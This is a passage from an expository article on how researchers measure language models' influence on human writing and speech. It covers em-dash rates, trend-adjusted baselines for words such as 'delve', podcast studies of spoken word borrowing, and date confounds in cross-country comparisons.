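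For the press releases, Czuma used only records from one collection method, because an older method had treated typography differently. Czuma also argues that em dashes did not just replace hyphens, since the hyphen rate stayed near 2.7 per thousand characters. This check is weak because the hyphen rate fell from 2.76 to 2.68 between 2024 and 2025, while the em dash rate rose by 0.10. The fall is within the normal variation between years, but it is nearly large enough to account for the new em dashes.

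The datelines left after Czuma's cleaning are a smaller concern, although Czuma treated the interpretation as exploratory because of them. They affected 7.0% of releases in 2021 and 4.9% in 2025, so they would have hidden some of the rise instead of causing it.

The rate could also rise because new writers arrived, even if no existing writer changed. The medRxiv preprints have 53,430 first authors, most of whom appear only once, so few can be compared with their own earlier writing. Czuma grouped each author's preprints when calculating the margin of error, which stops prolific authors from making the result look too certain but doesn't address turnover. The congressional data are better for this purpose because 224 offices published releases every year. In those offices, the rate rose from 0.103 in 2024 to 0.192 in 2025. However, staff write the releases and may have changed, and a new Congress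 began in January 2025. The rate in continuing offices rose about equally for both parties, which is some evidence against a purely political cause.

### Words that were already rising

Em dashes show no sign of a rise before ChatGPT. When Czuma split the earlier preprints at June 2021, the two halves differed by only 0.13 percentage points. But almost all of Juzek and Ward's 21 words were already becoming more common in PubMed, so an old baseline exaggerates how much a current model overuses them.

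Suppose people use a word 10 times per million words in 2020, and their use grows by 10% each year. By 2024, they use it 14.6 times per million. A model that uses it 30 times per million has an overuse ratio of 3 against human text from 2020, but about 2 against human text from 2024.

Projecting the human rate forward, as Kobak and colleagues do, removes most of this error. A straight line through the word's rates in 2021 and 2022 gives 14.3 for 2024, close to the true rate of 14.6. For 2032, the line would give 23 instead of the true 31. A projection is therefore accurate for a few years, but errors in the estimated trend grow with time.

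The earlier rise cannot explain why GPT-3.5 uses "delves" so much more than people do. Even if people had doubled their use of the word every year after 2020, they would have reached only 3.4 per million by 2024, and GPT-3.5 would still use it 55 times as often. The rise matters more for "underscore", which GPT-3.5 uses 2.4 times as often as people did in 2020. If people's use had grown by 25% a year, which is fast but not absurd, it would have matched GPT-3.5's by 2024.

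### Have people started to say the words?

To find out whether people's own vocabulary has changed, researchers need language that a model could not have supplied, and unscripted speech comes closest. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) collected 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology. They used equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022 for each podcast.

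Overall, 20 words that models overuse became about 23% more common, while their synonyms barely changed. "Delve" rose by 47%, from 2.93 to 4.30 per million, but those rates come from only about 30 and 50 occurrences, and the difference is not statistically significant. Six of the 20 words became less common, including "crucial" (down 25%) and "realm" (down 18%).

The samples were matched by number of episodes, not number of words, and Lex Fridman's podcast supplied 21% of the words before 2022 and 31% after it. Any word that he and his guests say more than other podcasters do would therefore seem to rise even if nobody's speech had changed. Changes in topic may also explain some of the increases. "Align" rose by 37%, and technology podcasts presumably talked more about aligning AI with human values after 2022.

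Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, used a much larger sample of 824,634 podcast episodes, after screening out those that sounded scripted. For each word, they found other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release, and used them to estimate how many episodes would have contained the word without ChatGPT. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than expected (95% interval 22% to 63%). It appeared in slightly fewer sports episodes than expected.

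"Delve" declined after mid-2024, and in the last six months of the data it was 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts. People may have begun to avoid it after hearing that it was a sign of AI. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which have had less publicity, stayed above their expected levels.

Yakura and colleagues also tested directly whether people pick up a chatbot's words. They had 496 participants play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The experiment shows that people can pick up a chatbot's words, but not that they keep using them for longer than a few minutes.

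Academic talks are weaker evidence, because speakers often prepare notes, which a model may have written. Yakura and colleagues found a similar pattern in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 machine learning papers with 1,000 conference presentations and found that words such as "significant" had become more frequent in both the abstracts and the talks.

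People's borrowing of words from models seems small compared with the change in writing. "Delve" rose by roughly half in the podcasts, but in PubMed it rose almost 15-fold between 2020 and 2024, from 0.58 to 8.50 per million. Scientists may borrow words more freely when they write than podcasters do when they talk, but this is unlikely to explain most of the difference, so models probably wrote most of the additional "delves".

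The two sources of change also need different treatment. If people really use a word 47% more often than before, a model's overuse ratio should fall by about a third, because people's use of the word is now closer to the model's. If the increase comes from model text that the researcher has mistaken for human writing, the fall in the ratio is an error.

### When a difference in date looks like a difference in dialect

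If Nigerians and Britons used a word equally often, and both used it 5% more each year, a Nigerian corpus from 2010 would contain the word about twice as often as a British corpus from 1995. Someone who ignored the dates would conclude that the word was typical of Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward did not adjust for dates when they compared the national parts of the International Corpus of English, so their comparison could contain this mistake.

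Holzwarth and colleagues' data show that a mismatch can be badly misleading. The researchers counted papers containing at least one of 251 words that models favor and grouped them by the first author's country.

| Country | Papers with at least one of the words, 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 93% | 97% |
| United Kingdom | 91% | 95% |
| China | 75% | 97% |
| South Korea | 72% | 96% |

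In 2022, Chinese authors used these words much less than British authors did. But comparing Chinese papers from 2025 with British papers from 2022 would suggest that Chinese authors are especially fond of them.

Taking both countries' papers from 2025 doesn't solve the problem. The gap has almost disappeared, but mainly because Chinese authors used models more. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that authors used a model on 82% of the Chinese papers and 28% of the British ones. Kobak and colleagues suggest that British authors may also be better at noticing and deleting a model's odd word choices, in which case the true difference in model use is smaller. Either way, comparing how Chinese and British scientists write without a model requires papers from the same years in both countries, all published before ChatGPT was released, as the web pages in GloWbE were.
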